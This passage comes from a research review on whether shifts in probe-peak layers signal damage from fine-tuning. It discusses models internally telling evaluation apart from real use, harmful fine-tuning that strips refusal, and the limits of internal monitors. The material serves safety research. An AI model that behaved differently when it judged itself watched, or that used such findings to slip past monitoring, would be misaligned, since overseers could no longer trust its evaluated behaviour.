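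Other comparisons measured how well a concept can be decoded, but not which layer decodes it best. Wu and Wei probed OLMo 3 and found that post-training lowered the error of truth probes for every number of training labels they tried. Laubrock's authorship probes changed little at the tokens of the text, where frozen probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. The largest single loss, 0.54, was in the top layers of OLMo 2.

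Further training for reasoning does not seem to change the general shape of the profile either. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning versions, using probes that predict whether a maths problem has a solution. In both kinds of model, the probes usually worked best in the middle-to-late layers, for example around layer 16 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reasoning versions had higher probe scores throughout.

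*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) found a similarly stable pattern for human preferences. Probes that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones also did best in the middle-to-late layers, and their accuracy was mostly similar before and after preference optimization. However, post-training weakened some distinctions. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse cultural backgrounds, the average activations for preferred and rejected answers moved closer together and in some cases no longer differed. This is a loss for anyone who wants the model to judge such preferences, even though the post-training was ordinary and successful by its developers' standards.

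The choice of test sentences may partly explain why the truth peak looks stable. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at matching depths when given web text. Their late layers differed only when the input was an instruction. A test of plain factual statements could therefore miss a shift that occurs in conversations.

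### Evaluation awareness across the Olmo 3 stages

Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see when a representation changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tracks how the model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use across four checkpoints: the base model, SFT, DPO and the final reasoning model, Think.

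They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer, the direction is the average difference between the paired prompts' activations at the last token. They then tested how well it distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real chat messages.

| Model | Cosine similarity, base and later stages | Cosine similarity among SFT, DPO and Think |
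|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.72 | at least 0.998 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.83 | at least 0.998 |

During SFT, the direction turned by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one, and by less than 4 degrees afterwards. AUROC also rose during SFT and then stayed roughly level.

None of this shows whether the peak moved. The similarities are between directions at a model's best layer, and a direction can rotate while the best layer stays the same. Heidari and colleagues plot AUROC against depth for all four stages, but they don't list the best layer for each stage or test for a shift.

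Their scoring method would also complicate such a test. In the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers. A direction that scores 0.3 separates the two groups as well as one that scores 0.7, but ranks them in the opposite order. Picking the layer with the highest AUROC would miss this separation, while a probe refitted to labelled benchmark questions and chat messages would detect it. If fine-tuning reversed the sign at one layer, the apparent peak could jump without any change in how decodable the distinction is.

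The layers where steering made the models more likely to mention being tested did change with post-training. They were scattered in the base models. After SFT, the effect was concentrated in fewer layers, which stayed much the same in later stages. These locations are approximate because Heidari and colleagues scored the effect at only every fourth layer of the smaller model and only at layers 22 to 40 of the larger one.

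In a test of whether OLMo 2 7B keeps track of information in its prompt, the largest change also came at SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. Recall errors fell from 194 in 400 to 58, and then only to 49 and 48 in the later stages.

So the normal amount of change depends on which checkpoints a developer compares. A change that may be unremarkable between a base model and its SFT version would be unusual between the SFT and DPO versions.

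### When the influential layer moves

Some studies did find that successful training moved a layer, but the layer in question was where information affects the output, not where a probe decodes it best. Zhang and colleagues' causal tracing is one of these. They compared Llama 2 7B with MetaMath, a version tuned for maths, with CodeLlama, and with a version they tuned on commonsense questions. For each layer, they added up how much restoring the clean activation raised the probability of each token of the correct answer:

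$$\mathrm{IE}(\ell) = \sum_{t} \Big[\, p\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{noise}}, v_{t,\ell}\big) - p\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{noise}}\big) \Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is token $t$ of the correct answer, $x_{\text{noise}}$ is the noisy input and $v_{t,\ell}$ is the clean activation. Zhang and colleagues averaged this quantity over many questions and rescaled the result to give each layer's share of the total influence. The largest shares were in the lower layers of the original model and in the higher layers of the fine-tuned models.

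These are shares, so the later layers' share can rise simply because the earlier layers matter less. The shift also may not be specific to the knowledge a model was trained on. CodeLlama was trained for code, but its influential layers shifted toward later ones on commonsense and maths questions too.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure what the traced models forgot, and their figures for forgetting on MMLU come from other training runs. But another of their experiments shows which layers are risky to change. They trained Llama 2 on maths while updating only some of its layers, then tested it on MMLU and on AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic word problems.

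| Layers allowed to change | MMLU (%) | AddSub (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| Lowest two | 40.37 | 3.29 |
| Lowest six | 41.71 | 11.14 |
| Highest two | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| Highest six | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Changing the highest layers improved the model's arithmetic and barely reduced its general knowledge, while changing only the lowest two lowered its MMLU score by more than three points and did not improve its arithmetic. If peaks behave similarly, a shift caused by changes in the late layers may often indicate harmless specialization. However, no one measured a probe peak in these runs.

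Instruction tuning can also separate the layer where information is decodable from the layer where it affects the answer. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) studied sentences like "Mary promised John to leave", where the reader has to work out who will leave. In base models, patching had its largest effect at the layer where the probe worked best, but in instruction-tuned models the largest effect came ten layers later. A developer who tracked only the probe's peak could miss this change.

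An influential layer can also move earlier. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, trained an image classifier on blurred or noisy photographs. Training on strong blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, with little or no change on clean images. Using a version of the logit lens, they found that the correct class reached the top of the ranking at an earlier layer than before.

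That average covers only images for which the correct class came top at some layer. If the fine-tuned model solved additional, harder images, these would probably have pushed its average later, so the selection does not obviously explain the result. But the earlier average does not mean that the probe peak also moved earlier. When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on noisy images, the probe peak moved to the last layer. An earlier average and a later peak can occur in the same model, because the correct answer can appear sooner and still become easier to decode up to the last layer.

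*Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) examined another kind of peak, the layer whose activations best predicted people's brain activity. This peak moved to a later layer after instruction tuning, but the layers that improved most were early ones in Qwen and middle-to-late ones in InternVL.

### The talkie study

The most direct report of shifting peaks for many concepts in one chat model is a blog post by bigsnarfdude (2026), a pseudonymous researcher. It compares the base, SFT and final versions of talkie, a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and of OLMo 3 7B. For each of about ten contrasts, bigsnarfdude ran 50 pairs of prompts, such as a description of an emergency and a neutral prompt of the same length. The score at each layer is the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, divided by the typical activation norm at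 that layer.

In talkie, the peaks for authority, monitoring and deployment moved from layers 21–23 to layers 37–38, or from about 55% to 93% of the model's depth. The peak for evaluation awareness stayed at layer 25, and the peak for being watched by other people at layer 15. According to the post, for the contrasts whose peaks moved, SFT produced most of the increase in size and DPO moved the peaks.

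In OLMo 3, the peaks for six of eight contrasts moved to layers 25 to 27. The post places these layers at 89 to 96% of the model's depth, which assumes 28 layers. Heidari and colleagues steered layers 0 to 31 of the 7-billion-parameter model, so it has 32 layers and the correct range is about 78 to 84%. The peaks still moved, but they ended up farther from the output than the post suggests.

The score ignores how much activations vary within each group, so it does not measure decodability. If training doubles both the distance between the group averages and the spread around them at layer 37, the score doubles there while a linear probe does no better. Results on evaluation awareness in OLMo 3 7B suggest that this matters in practice. It weakened during post-training by bigsnarfdude's measure, while Heidari and colleagues found that AUROC rose, though they used different prompts.

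A control test failed as well. If post-training had strengthened these concepts in particular, unrelated differences between prompts should have grown less. But a control contrast about transit grew 4.09-fold between the base and final models, while the contrast for emergencies grew 2.76-fold. Bigsnarfdude accepts that the increases in size are therefore not specific to the concepts, but argues that the changes of layer are unaffected because they compare the concepts with one another. This argument is only partly convincing, because if the late layers now amplify all differences between texts, the peaks of unrelated contrasts may have moved there too, and the post does not give their positions.

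bigsnarfdude tried to change talkie's behaviour by removing the strongest directions at layers 15, 22 and 37. None of them had a clearly larger effect than a random direction. At layer 15, almost any disturbance of the same size changed the model's probability of complying by 16 to 27 percentage points.

The study used one random seed and 50 items per contrast and reported no confidence intervals, so it cannot reliably estimate the size of a normal shift. Several peaks moved about 15 layers to the same region, which is unlikely to be chance alone, so something about the late layers probably changed. But this may have been a general change in scale rather than in where these concepts are easiest to decode. The study also did not test general abilities, so it cannot show that the shifts were harmless.

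### How large a shift should raise an alarm?

The studies differ in what they measured, and few of them tested an ability in the same models:

| Study | What it measured | Movement | Ability tested alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durrani and colleagues | Refitted probes for linguistic properties | Upper layers lost information | The fine-tuning task |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | Refitted probes at four layers | Earlier after long training | The fine-tuning task, which improved |
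| Ying and colleagues | Refitted truth probes | None | None linked to the peak |
| Du and colleagues | Activation patching for facts | Little or none | None linked to the location |
| Heidari and colleagues | AUROC and steering | Peak unclear, steering more concentrated | How often the model mentions being tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Causal tracing | Later | General knowledge, but in other runs |
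| Gao and colleagues | First correct prediction | Earlier | Accuracy, which improved or stayed level |
| bigsnarfdude | Distance between averages | Later for some contrasts, none for others | None |

The direction of a shift doesn't show whether training did damage, since successful training moved some measures earlier and others later. No single distance threshold would work for every concept either. A threshold above the largest shift in talkie would have to be around 40% of the model's depth. Truth peaked at 64 to 80% of the depth in the Qwen2.5 models, so its peak could move at most 36% of the depth towards the output and would never reach that threshold.

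Each concept therefore needs its own threshold. For truth, the little evidence there is, from a few Llama and Qwen models, suggests that ordinary post-training doesn't move the peak, so any shift clearly larger than measurement error would be unusual. For a concept like monitoring, a shift of 15 layers might be normal.

A developer could set the threshold by making several harmless fine-tuning runs and raising an alarm only when a new shift is larger than all of theirs. If the new run is harmless and otherwise similar to $n$ control runs, each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to have the largest shift, so

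$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 19 control runs, the false alarm rate is at most 5%. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, where 50 do damage and 40 of those raise an alarm, there would be up to about 48 false alarms, and nearly half of the flagged models would be damaged. Lowering the rate to 1% takes 99 control runs, and about four in five flagged models would then be damaged. Both estimates assume that the higher threshold still catches 80% of the damaging runs, which nobody has tested.

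The control runs also need to start from the same stage of post-training and take about as many steps as the run under test. With controls trained on 1,000 examples, BERT's normal shift would have appeared to be one layer at most, and the full runs on QQP and MNLI would both have raised an alarm. Also requiring the peak's height to fall would not have prevented these alarms, because the best probe score fell by 15 to 20 points in the two models that performed best on their own tasks.

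## What happens across the layers when fine-tuning does damage?

Damage from fine-tuning follows no consistent pattern across the layers. In some damaged models, concepts become harder to decode mainly near the output, while in others this also happens in the middle layers. In the most detailed study of a collapse, the worst-affected depth changed within a few training steps.

The studies also measured different things. A decodability profile shows how well a probe does at each layer, and a similarity profile shows how much the activations at each layer have changed. A causal profile shows where putting back the original model's layers or activations restores a lost ability. Only a decodability profile can reveal a peak shift, and none of the studies below reports how far the peak moved.

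### Catastrophic forgetting in BERT and similar models

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network learns something new. Wu, Caccia and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning*, trained BERT and four other models on sequences of small classification tasks, each with ten new classes. On requests to a digital assistant, BERT ended with an average accuracy of 51.2% when given the task each request belonged to, compared with 97.1% for a BERT trained on all the tasks at once. Without that information, the accuracies were 15.1% and 95.7%.

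To find where forgetting occurred, Wu and colleagues measured decodability at each of BERT's 12 layers without training a probe. They averaged the activations for each class and assigned every test example to the class with the nearest average. Sequential training gave lower accuracy than joint training in both the middle and the last layers. The scores are somewhat too high because each test example was included in its own class's average, but this affects both kinds of training.

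The fragile layers also differ between architectures, according to AI-SCHOLAR's *Comparing Prior Learning Language Models In Continuous Learning*, a summary of the paper. The inner layers of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, were more vulnerable than those of BERT and RoBERTa. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so training cannot change its last layers without changing the others.

It is less clear how much BERT loses internally. In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) refitted probes after sequential training and found that BERT still represented earlier tasks well.

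Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning*, came closer to testing the warning sign, because they both measured damage and probed all 12 layers of BERT. They trained BERT to sort questions by topic, then to rate reviews, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and finally recognize grammatical sentences. After each task, they refitted small non-linear probes for seven linguistic properties. They measured damage by how much worse the model learned each new task than a fresh copy of BERT did.

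Probe accuracy changed mainly in layers 6 to 12. The first three tasks lowered most of the scores there step by step, but the grammar task raised them again, sometimes above the original BERT's. When Luo and colleagues reversed the task order, the grammar task, now first, raised all seven scores in the upper layers, and the later tasks lowered them.

So the upper half of the profile depends heavily on which task came last. In the first task order, the upper half had partly recovered by the end, although the model scored 0.55 percentage points lower on the grammar task than a fresh BERT trained on the same task.

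The height of the profile was a better guide to damage. Across four models and six task orders, the drop in syntactic probe accuracy at the last layer correlated at 0.63 with the loss in learning ability. The correlations for individual models, calculated from the published results, are 0.68 for BERT and between 0.92 and 0.97 for the other three, but each is based on only six task orders.

This relationship did not hold when Luo and colleagues used training methods designed to prevent forgetting. One method, which penalizes changes to the model's representations, helped BERT keep more of its syntactic and semantic information than ordinary training did, but BERT learned new tasks less well. Replay, which mixes in examples from earlier tasks, raised BERT's final average accuracy across the tasks from 47.8% to 67.6% in the first task order, yet the probes lost more accuracy than with ordinary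 training. An internal signal that tracks damage under one training method may therefore be misleading under another.

### A collapse in the first few training steps

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, followed damage almost step by step in three models that transcribe speech: Qwen3-ASR, MiMo-Audio and FireRed-LLM. They fine-tuned the models on 387 hours of recordings in five Chinese dialects, changing only the part that produces text. They trained each model for 391 steps at each of three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights.

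They measured performance by the character error rate (CER):

$$\mathrm{CER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra characters, and $N$ is the length of the correct transcript. The error rate on dialects showed whether the model had learned the new task, and the error rate on Mandarin showed what it had forgotten.

| Learning rate | FireRed-LLM | Qwen3-ASR | MiMo-Audio |
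|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | Learned smoothly, Mandarin almost unchanged | Mild early decline and recovery, then gradual loss of Mandarin | Mild early decline and recovery, then gradual loss of Mandarin |
| $10^{-4}$ | Sharp collapse and recovery, lasting loss of Mandarin | Sharp collapse and recovery, lasting loss of Mandarin | Sharp collapse, remained badly degraded |
| $10^{-3}$ | Sharp collapse, only partial recovery | Sharp collapse, only partial recovery | Sharp collapse, only partial recovery |

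The evaluation loss, which developers normally watch during training, barely changed during the temporary collapses. It did reveal the failures at the highest learning rate, ending at more than twice the level of the successful runs. A likely reason it barely changed during the collapses is that it scores each token with the correct preceding text supplied. When the model transcribes a recording, it has to continue from its own output, so one mistake can lead to many more.

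To see which layers were involved, Wang and colleagues built hybrid models. One kind used the original model's layers up to layer $n$ and the fine-tuned model's layers above it:

$$\big[\,\text{original layers } 1,\dots,n \;;\; \text{fine-tuned layers } n+1,\dots,L\,\big]$$

The other kind swapped the two sources. They measured the error rate on dialect speech for both kinds at every layer boundary, for each of the first ten training steps of all nine runs. If putting in the original model's first 12 layers restores recognition, the fine-tuned versions of those layers contributed to the collapse. The resulting profile is causal and shows how well the two models' layers work together, not decodability.

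The original and fine-tuned layers were least compatible at different depths in different models and at different training steps. At the middle learning rate, errors in the first ten steps peaked at step 3 in Qwen3-ASR and step 5 in FireRed-LLM. By step 10, when recognition was recovering, the mismatch was smaller and generally varied more smoothly across layers. At the highest learning rate, the mismatch spread across the whole network, and no single region of original layers consistently restored recognition.

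A hybrid can fail even when neither part has lost information. Suppose fine-tuning rotates all the activations at layer 12 and the later layers adapt to the rotation. The fine-tuned model works, and a refitted probe at layer 12 does as well as before. But a hybrid that joins the original and fine-tuned models at that layer can fail, because its upper layers were trained on differently encoded input. So the layer where the two models are least compatible could move a long way while the layer where the concept is most decodable stays the same.

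The hybrids also cover only the first ten steps and only dialect speech. They leave out the slow loss of Mandarin, the damage that remained in the models that otherwise trained successfully.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the early collapse caused this later forgetting. They trained a second copy of the model with the update

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s + a_s u_s + b_s u^{*}_s$$

where $\theta_s$ is the copy's weights, $u_s$ is the update its own training calls for, and $u^{*}_s$ is the update from the ordinary run. The copy started by following scaled updates from the ordinary run and gradually switched to its own, with fully ordinary training after step 70. In Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM at the middle learning rate, this avoided the sharp collapse. Mandarin errors still rose later, toward the level of the ordinary run.

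Models can therefore forget later without collapsing early. A monitor of the model's internals that detected every collapse in the first ten steps could still miss the lasting damage. It would also flag models that soon recovered and learned the dialects about as well as they did at the lowest learning rate.

Another internal measure separated stable from failed training more clearly. At each step, the researchers calculated the gradient (the direction training pushes the weights) for each of the five dialects and estimated how many independent directions these gradients covered. In the successful runs, the number quickly rose to nearly 5, the maximum, and stayed there. In the failed runs, it stayed low or kept fluctuating. But Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM lost some of their Mandarin ability at the middle learning rate, even though those runs counted as successful, so this measure detects unstable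 training better than forgetting.

### Where original activations restore refusal

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* gives a causal profile of a different kind of damage. The researchers studied six chat models whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell from at least 91% to at most 6% after harmful fine-tuning. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text and replaced all of the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, for both the prompt and every new token.

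Refusal came back abruptly as the replacement moved to later layers. In one set of runs on a 32-layer Llama model, replacing the activations at layer 12 with the original model's restored refusal on at most 5% of requests, while replacing them at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91%. Activations from the original model's run on an unrelated harmless prompt almost never restored refusal, so undamaged activations alone were not enough.

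The researchers define the recovery depth as the shallowest measured layer at which refusal reaches half the level they get by replacing the last layer's activations. It was greater after more harmful training in all six models:

| Model | Recovery depth after the least harmful training that removed refusal (% of layers) | Recovery depth after the most harmful training tested (% of layers) |
|---|---|---|
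| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 53 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 41 | 47 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 34 | 50 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 38 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 65 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 68 | 81 |

The average recovery depth increased in all six models, but they represent only four independent families, which weakens the statistical evidence. Tulu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, and the two OLMo models are related. If each family were equally likely to move in either direction, all four would move deeper by chance with probability $(1/2)^4 = 0.0625$. The increase in Tulu 3 also averaged only two layers, less than the three-layer spacing of the measurements. The average recovery depth did not change in any model between the two largest amounts of harmful training.

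The recovery depth measures something different from the layer where a probe scores highest. Replacing the activations at a later layer undoes more of the damage below it, so recovery tends to rise with depth and then stay high. A probe uses only the information at its own layer, and its score can rise and then fall. In the original Llama model, probes for harmful requests did about equally well at layers 9, 14, 19 and 24, with an AUROC between 0.958 and 0.972, so their scores gave no sign of the jump in recovery between layers 12 and 15.

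The recovery depth could not serve as an early warning either, because the researchers measured it only in models that had already stopped refusing most harmful requests. They left out runs in which the model still refused more than 20% of harmful requests.

### What probes still detect after refusal is gone

The same researchers trained probes on the original models to separate harmful from benign prompts, then applied them to the damaged models without retraining them. They tested four depths in six models, with three training runs each, for 72 cases in total. The AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995, so the probes still ranked most harmful prompts above benign ones. But with the old threshold, accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cases, where guessing would give 50%.

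A shift in all the scores can cause this. Suppose harmful prompts originally score around 2, benign prompts around −2, and the threshold is 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the probe now classifies nearly everything as benign. In the 72 cases, accuracy at the old threshold was lower where the scores had moved further (rank correlation −0.80).

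The AUROC figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested the probes on the same prompts they trained them on. For the Llama model, the AUROC on new prompts was between 0.824 and 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that used only the words.

The frozen probes do show a pattern across the layers. The next table compares the original and damaged models after the researchers reset the threshold using benign prompts. The accuracy figures come from 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, so a probe that called every prompt harmful would score 0.67.

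| Layer (of 32) | Llama, original (AUROC) | Llama, damaged (accuracy) | OLMo 2 7B, original (AUROC) | OLMo 2 7B, damaged (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.958 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.946 | 0.96–0.97 |
| 14 | 0.972 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.970 | 0.88–0.91 |
| 19 | 0.971 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.976 | 0.72–0.75 |
| 24 | 0.965 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.976 | 0.63–0.70 |

The probes did best at layer 14 or later in the original models and at layer 9, the earliest layer tested, in the damaged ones. This isn't good evidence that the peak shifted toward the input, because the two columns use different scores and rotation alone can make a frozen probe worse. Refitted probes at every layer could have settled the question, but the researchers did not report any for the damaged models.

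A refitted probe that still separates harmful from benign prompts after fine-tuning is little evidence that the model still refuses the harmful ones. Probes refitted on three base models, which had never been through the post-training that teaches refusal, separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC between 0.907 and 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat versions. So most of this information comes from pretraining. A model can represent that a request is harmful without having learned to refuse it, and harmful fine-tuning can remove the refusal while leaving that representation largely intact.

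### Similarity profiles and recent work on forgetting

Similarity studies more often point to the layers near the output. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on five different tasks. On the same inputs, the copies' activations stayed alike in the lower layers and diverged in the deeper ones. The paper measures the similarity of two activation vectors $r$ and $r'$ by

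$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert r - r' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This score depends on the size of the activations. With $\sigma = 1$, the value the researchers used when merging models, two vectors a distance of 1 apart have a similarity of 0.61. If the activations are eight times larger and change by the same proportion, the distance is 8 and the similarity is almost zero. Typical activations grew about eightfold with depth in the small OLMo model that Reblitz-Richardson measured, so part of the divergence in deep layers may come from their larger activations.

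The researchers used the similarity scores to decide how much of each model to keep at each layer when merging a fine-tuned model with the original. The merged models did better than models merged by other methods on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. The scores are therefore useful for reducing forgetting, but this result doesn't show that the layers that diverged most caused the forgetting.

The amount of internal change is also hard to compare across models. Li and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much fine-tuning changed attention patterns. The average divergence was roughly 7 to 10 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and below 1 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Both models generally got worse at other kinds of task, so a small internal change did not mean a model had kept its other abilities.

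*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) appears to contradict the late-layer pattern. It reports that representations collapse in the middle layers of ten open-weight models trained in turn on code, maths and medical questions. CKA similarity between the models before and after training was only 0.41 to 0.61 in those layers, and accuracy on the code task fell by 34 to 47 percentage points.

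I would not rely on this result. The paper plots CKA and other measures of change against depth, but it gives exact CKA values only for the middle layers. It also reports fine-tuning ten closed models, including Claude and GPT models, without explaining how this was done without access to their weights. It doesn't state what hardware was used to train open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The correlation between mid-layer CKA and lost accuracy works out at −0.99 across ten very different architectures, which is suspiciously strong.

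### Does damage have a signature in depth?

Most often, concepts become less decodable near the output. This happens in BERT after fine-tuning on most of the tasks that Luo and colleagues used, and in the robot model that Hackett and colleagues probed. But successful fine-tuning also changes the late layers most, so this pattern does not distinguish damage from specialization. Wu and colleagues also found losses in BERT's middle layers, and the collapse in the speech models had no fixed location.

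A more promising idea is that worse damage reaches more of the network. In the speech models, the mismatch between original and fine-tuned layers was widespread at the highest learning rate, where the models never fully recovered. In the chat models, recovery depth was greater after more harmful training. Both results come from causal measurements, though, and it is unknown whether decodability follows the same pattern.

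Even if it does, the peak layer would be a poor measure of severity. In the earlier three-layer example, halving d′ in the upper two layers moved the peak, but halving it in all three did not. So if damage spread from the upper layers to the whole network, the peak would move and then return to where it started.

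## Can an ability be lost while its concept stays decodable?

A model can lose an ability while the concept behind it stays decodable. If fine-tuning damages only readout, meaning the model's use of the concept, then decodability across layers keeps the same profile and the warning sign doesn't appear. This looks like what happens when harmful fine-tuning ends refusal but leaves harmful prompts separable from harmless ones. Researchers have found other cases in counting, recall and judging who wrote a text. In some of the same studies, however, the concept did become harder to decode at token positions that many studies leave out, which is evidence against damage to readout alone.

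### The wrapper account of fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used models small enough that they knew exactly what each one had learned. They trained a six-layer transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Its tasks included counting how often a given letter occurs, and in one version 99.9% of the counting examples were for the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

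Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning quickly ruined the model's accuracy at counting a's. But linear probes refitted at each layer could still decode the number of a's, and in most runs the probes' accuracy varied across layers much as it did in the original model. The paper didn't report peak layers, but this is close to a direct test of the warning sign, which would have failed to detect the loss.

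They call the change a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of an intact ability. To find it, they looked for the neurons whose removal would most improve the model's ability to count occurrences of "a". After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model worse at the new task.

Retraining gave more mixed results. Models that had often practised counting b during pretraining could count a again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with almost no practice on b needed 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had only learned to count b. Needing a third fewer steps is weak evidence that the ability was still intact, so for these models the argument depends mainly on the probes and the deleted neurons.

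Fine-tuning at a learning rate ten times higher did real damage, lowering probe accuracy as well in the models with little training on b. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues compiled a counting program directly into a transformer's weights. Fine-tuning at a very high learning rate destroyed the mechanism, and gentle retraining did not restore it.

They found a similar pattern in a 12-layer model that writes children's stories. They fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, in one version by pairing requests for a twist with stories that had none. Only 12% of that version's stories then contained a twist, the same share as for a model that had never seen a story with one. After 30 steps of retraining, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned version and 31% for the model that had never seen a twist. Probes for twists lost little accuracy at any layer. However, these probes only had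 to recognize a twist in a finished story, which is probably easier than writing one, so they show that part of the ability survived.

### Recall during reinforcement learning

The same thing may have happened in a much larger model, Olmo 3 7B, during a reinforcement learning run on code in which recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 while refitted probes showed no trend. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* used prompts that matched ten names with ten one-word tasks, added some distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. The probes had to decode the same answer from the residual stream at the last token.

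The researchers warn that failing to detect a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed the same. This matters here because the run had only five usable checkpoints. With five points, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if probe accuracy falls from each checkpoint to the next, so the test could easily have missed a real decline. The evidence that recall fell is not overwhelming either, since the drop is about two standard errors with 300 prompts per checkpoint.

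In another series of measurements in the paper, also taken during reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of refitted probes did fall, from 0.864 to 0.792, and that of a frozen probe fell to 0.714. So the answer had become somewhat harder to decode, although less so than the frozen probe alone would suggest. The paper does not track the peak layer in either series.

A probe that is right when the model is wrong doesn't establish that the right answer reaches the end of the network and gets lost in the last step, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* shows with a small example. Suppose the right answer $Z$ is either 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z - 2$. The score for answer 1 is then −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0, but you can still work out the right answer from the two scores.

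The researchers tested whether Pythia-1.4B loses information at this step by training one decoder on the final residual stream and another on the scores of the candidate answers. On questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the decoders were about equally accurate, at 14% and 18%. There was no sign that the step had discarded information, though the decoders had only 20 training examples per answer.

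### Judgements that post-training makes worse or better

Laubrock measured both the representations and the answers of six open base models and their post-trained versions. Laubrock gave the models 641 German texts (chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries) and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. The score for each text was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". Laubrock used AUROC to measure how well this score ranked the AI texts above the human ones, then converted the AUROC to d′ with the same formula as in the three-layer example. A negative d′ means that the score tended to be higher for human texts than for AI texts. A model that always answers "human" can still have a high d′ if it favors that answer less strongly for the AI texts.

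Probes two thirds of the way up the network had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was mostly near zero, and often below it. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), equivalent to a fall of about 0.1 in AUROC near chance. The largest drop was in Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries, from 1.64 to 0.68. But d′ fell under all three prompt wordings in only eight of Laubrock's 18 comparisons.

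Probes on the text itself changed little, but this is a weak result because the concept is easy to decode from the words alone. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, and a probe on the chats' input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached a d′ of 1.48. A probe will probably find such a concept after almost any fine-tuning, whether or not the model can still use it.

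For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training mostly had the opposite effect. The highest possible d′ in this test was 4.54.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
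| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Apertus went from ranking most statements backwards to ranking them perfectly, but the refitted probe's score did not change. Laubrock did detect the change by training a probe on simple statements and testing it on negated ones within the same model. The probe's d′ was −1.43 in the base version of Apertus and 3.05 after supervised fine-tuning. The negative value is the same kind of reversal that Poulis and colleagues found in early layers. So testing whether a probe generalizes to new wordings can reveal changes that a probe trained directly on those wordings misses.

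Laubrock also deliberately caused a misreading by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles. The d′ of the model's answers rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments, but on the chats it was −0.58, compared with −0.21 after training with random labels. This is probably because features typical of AI-written news are more typical of humans in chats. Refitted probes still decoded the authorship of the chats with a d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model. Accurate training data had made the model worse at a related task with little change in what the probes could decode, even at the token where the model forms its answer.

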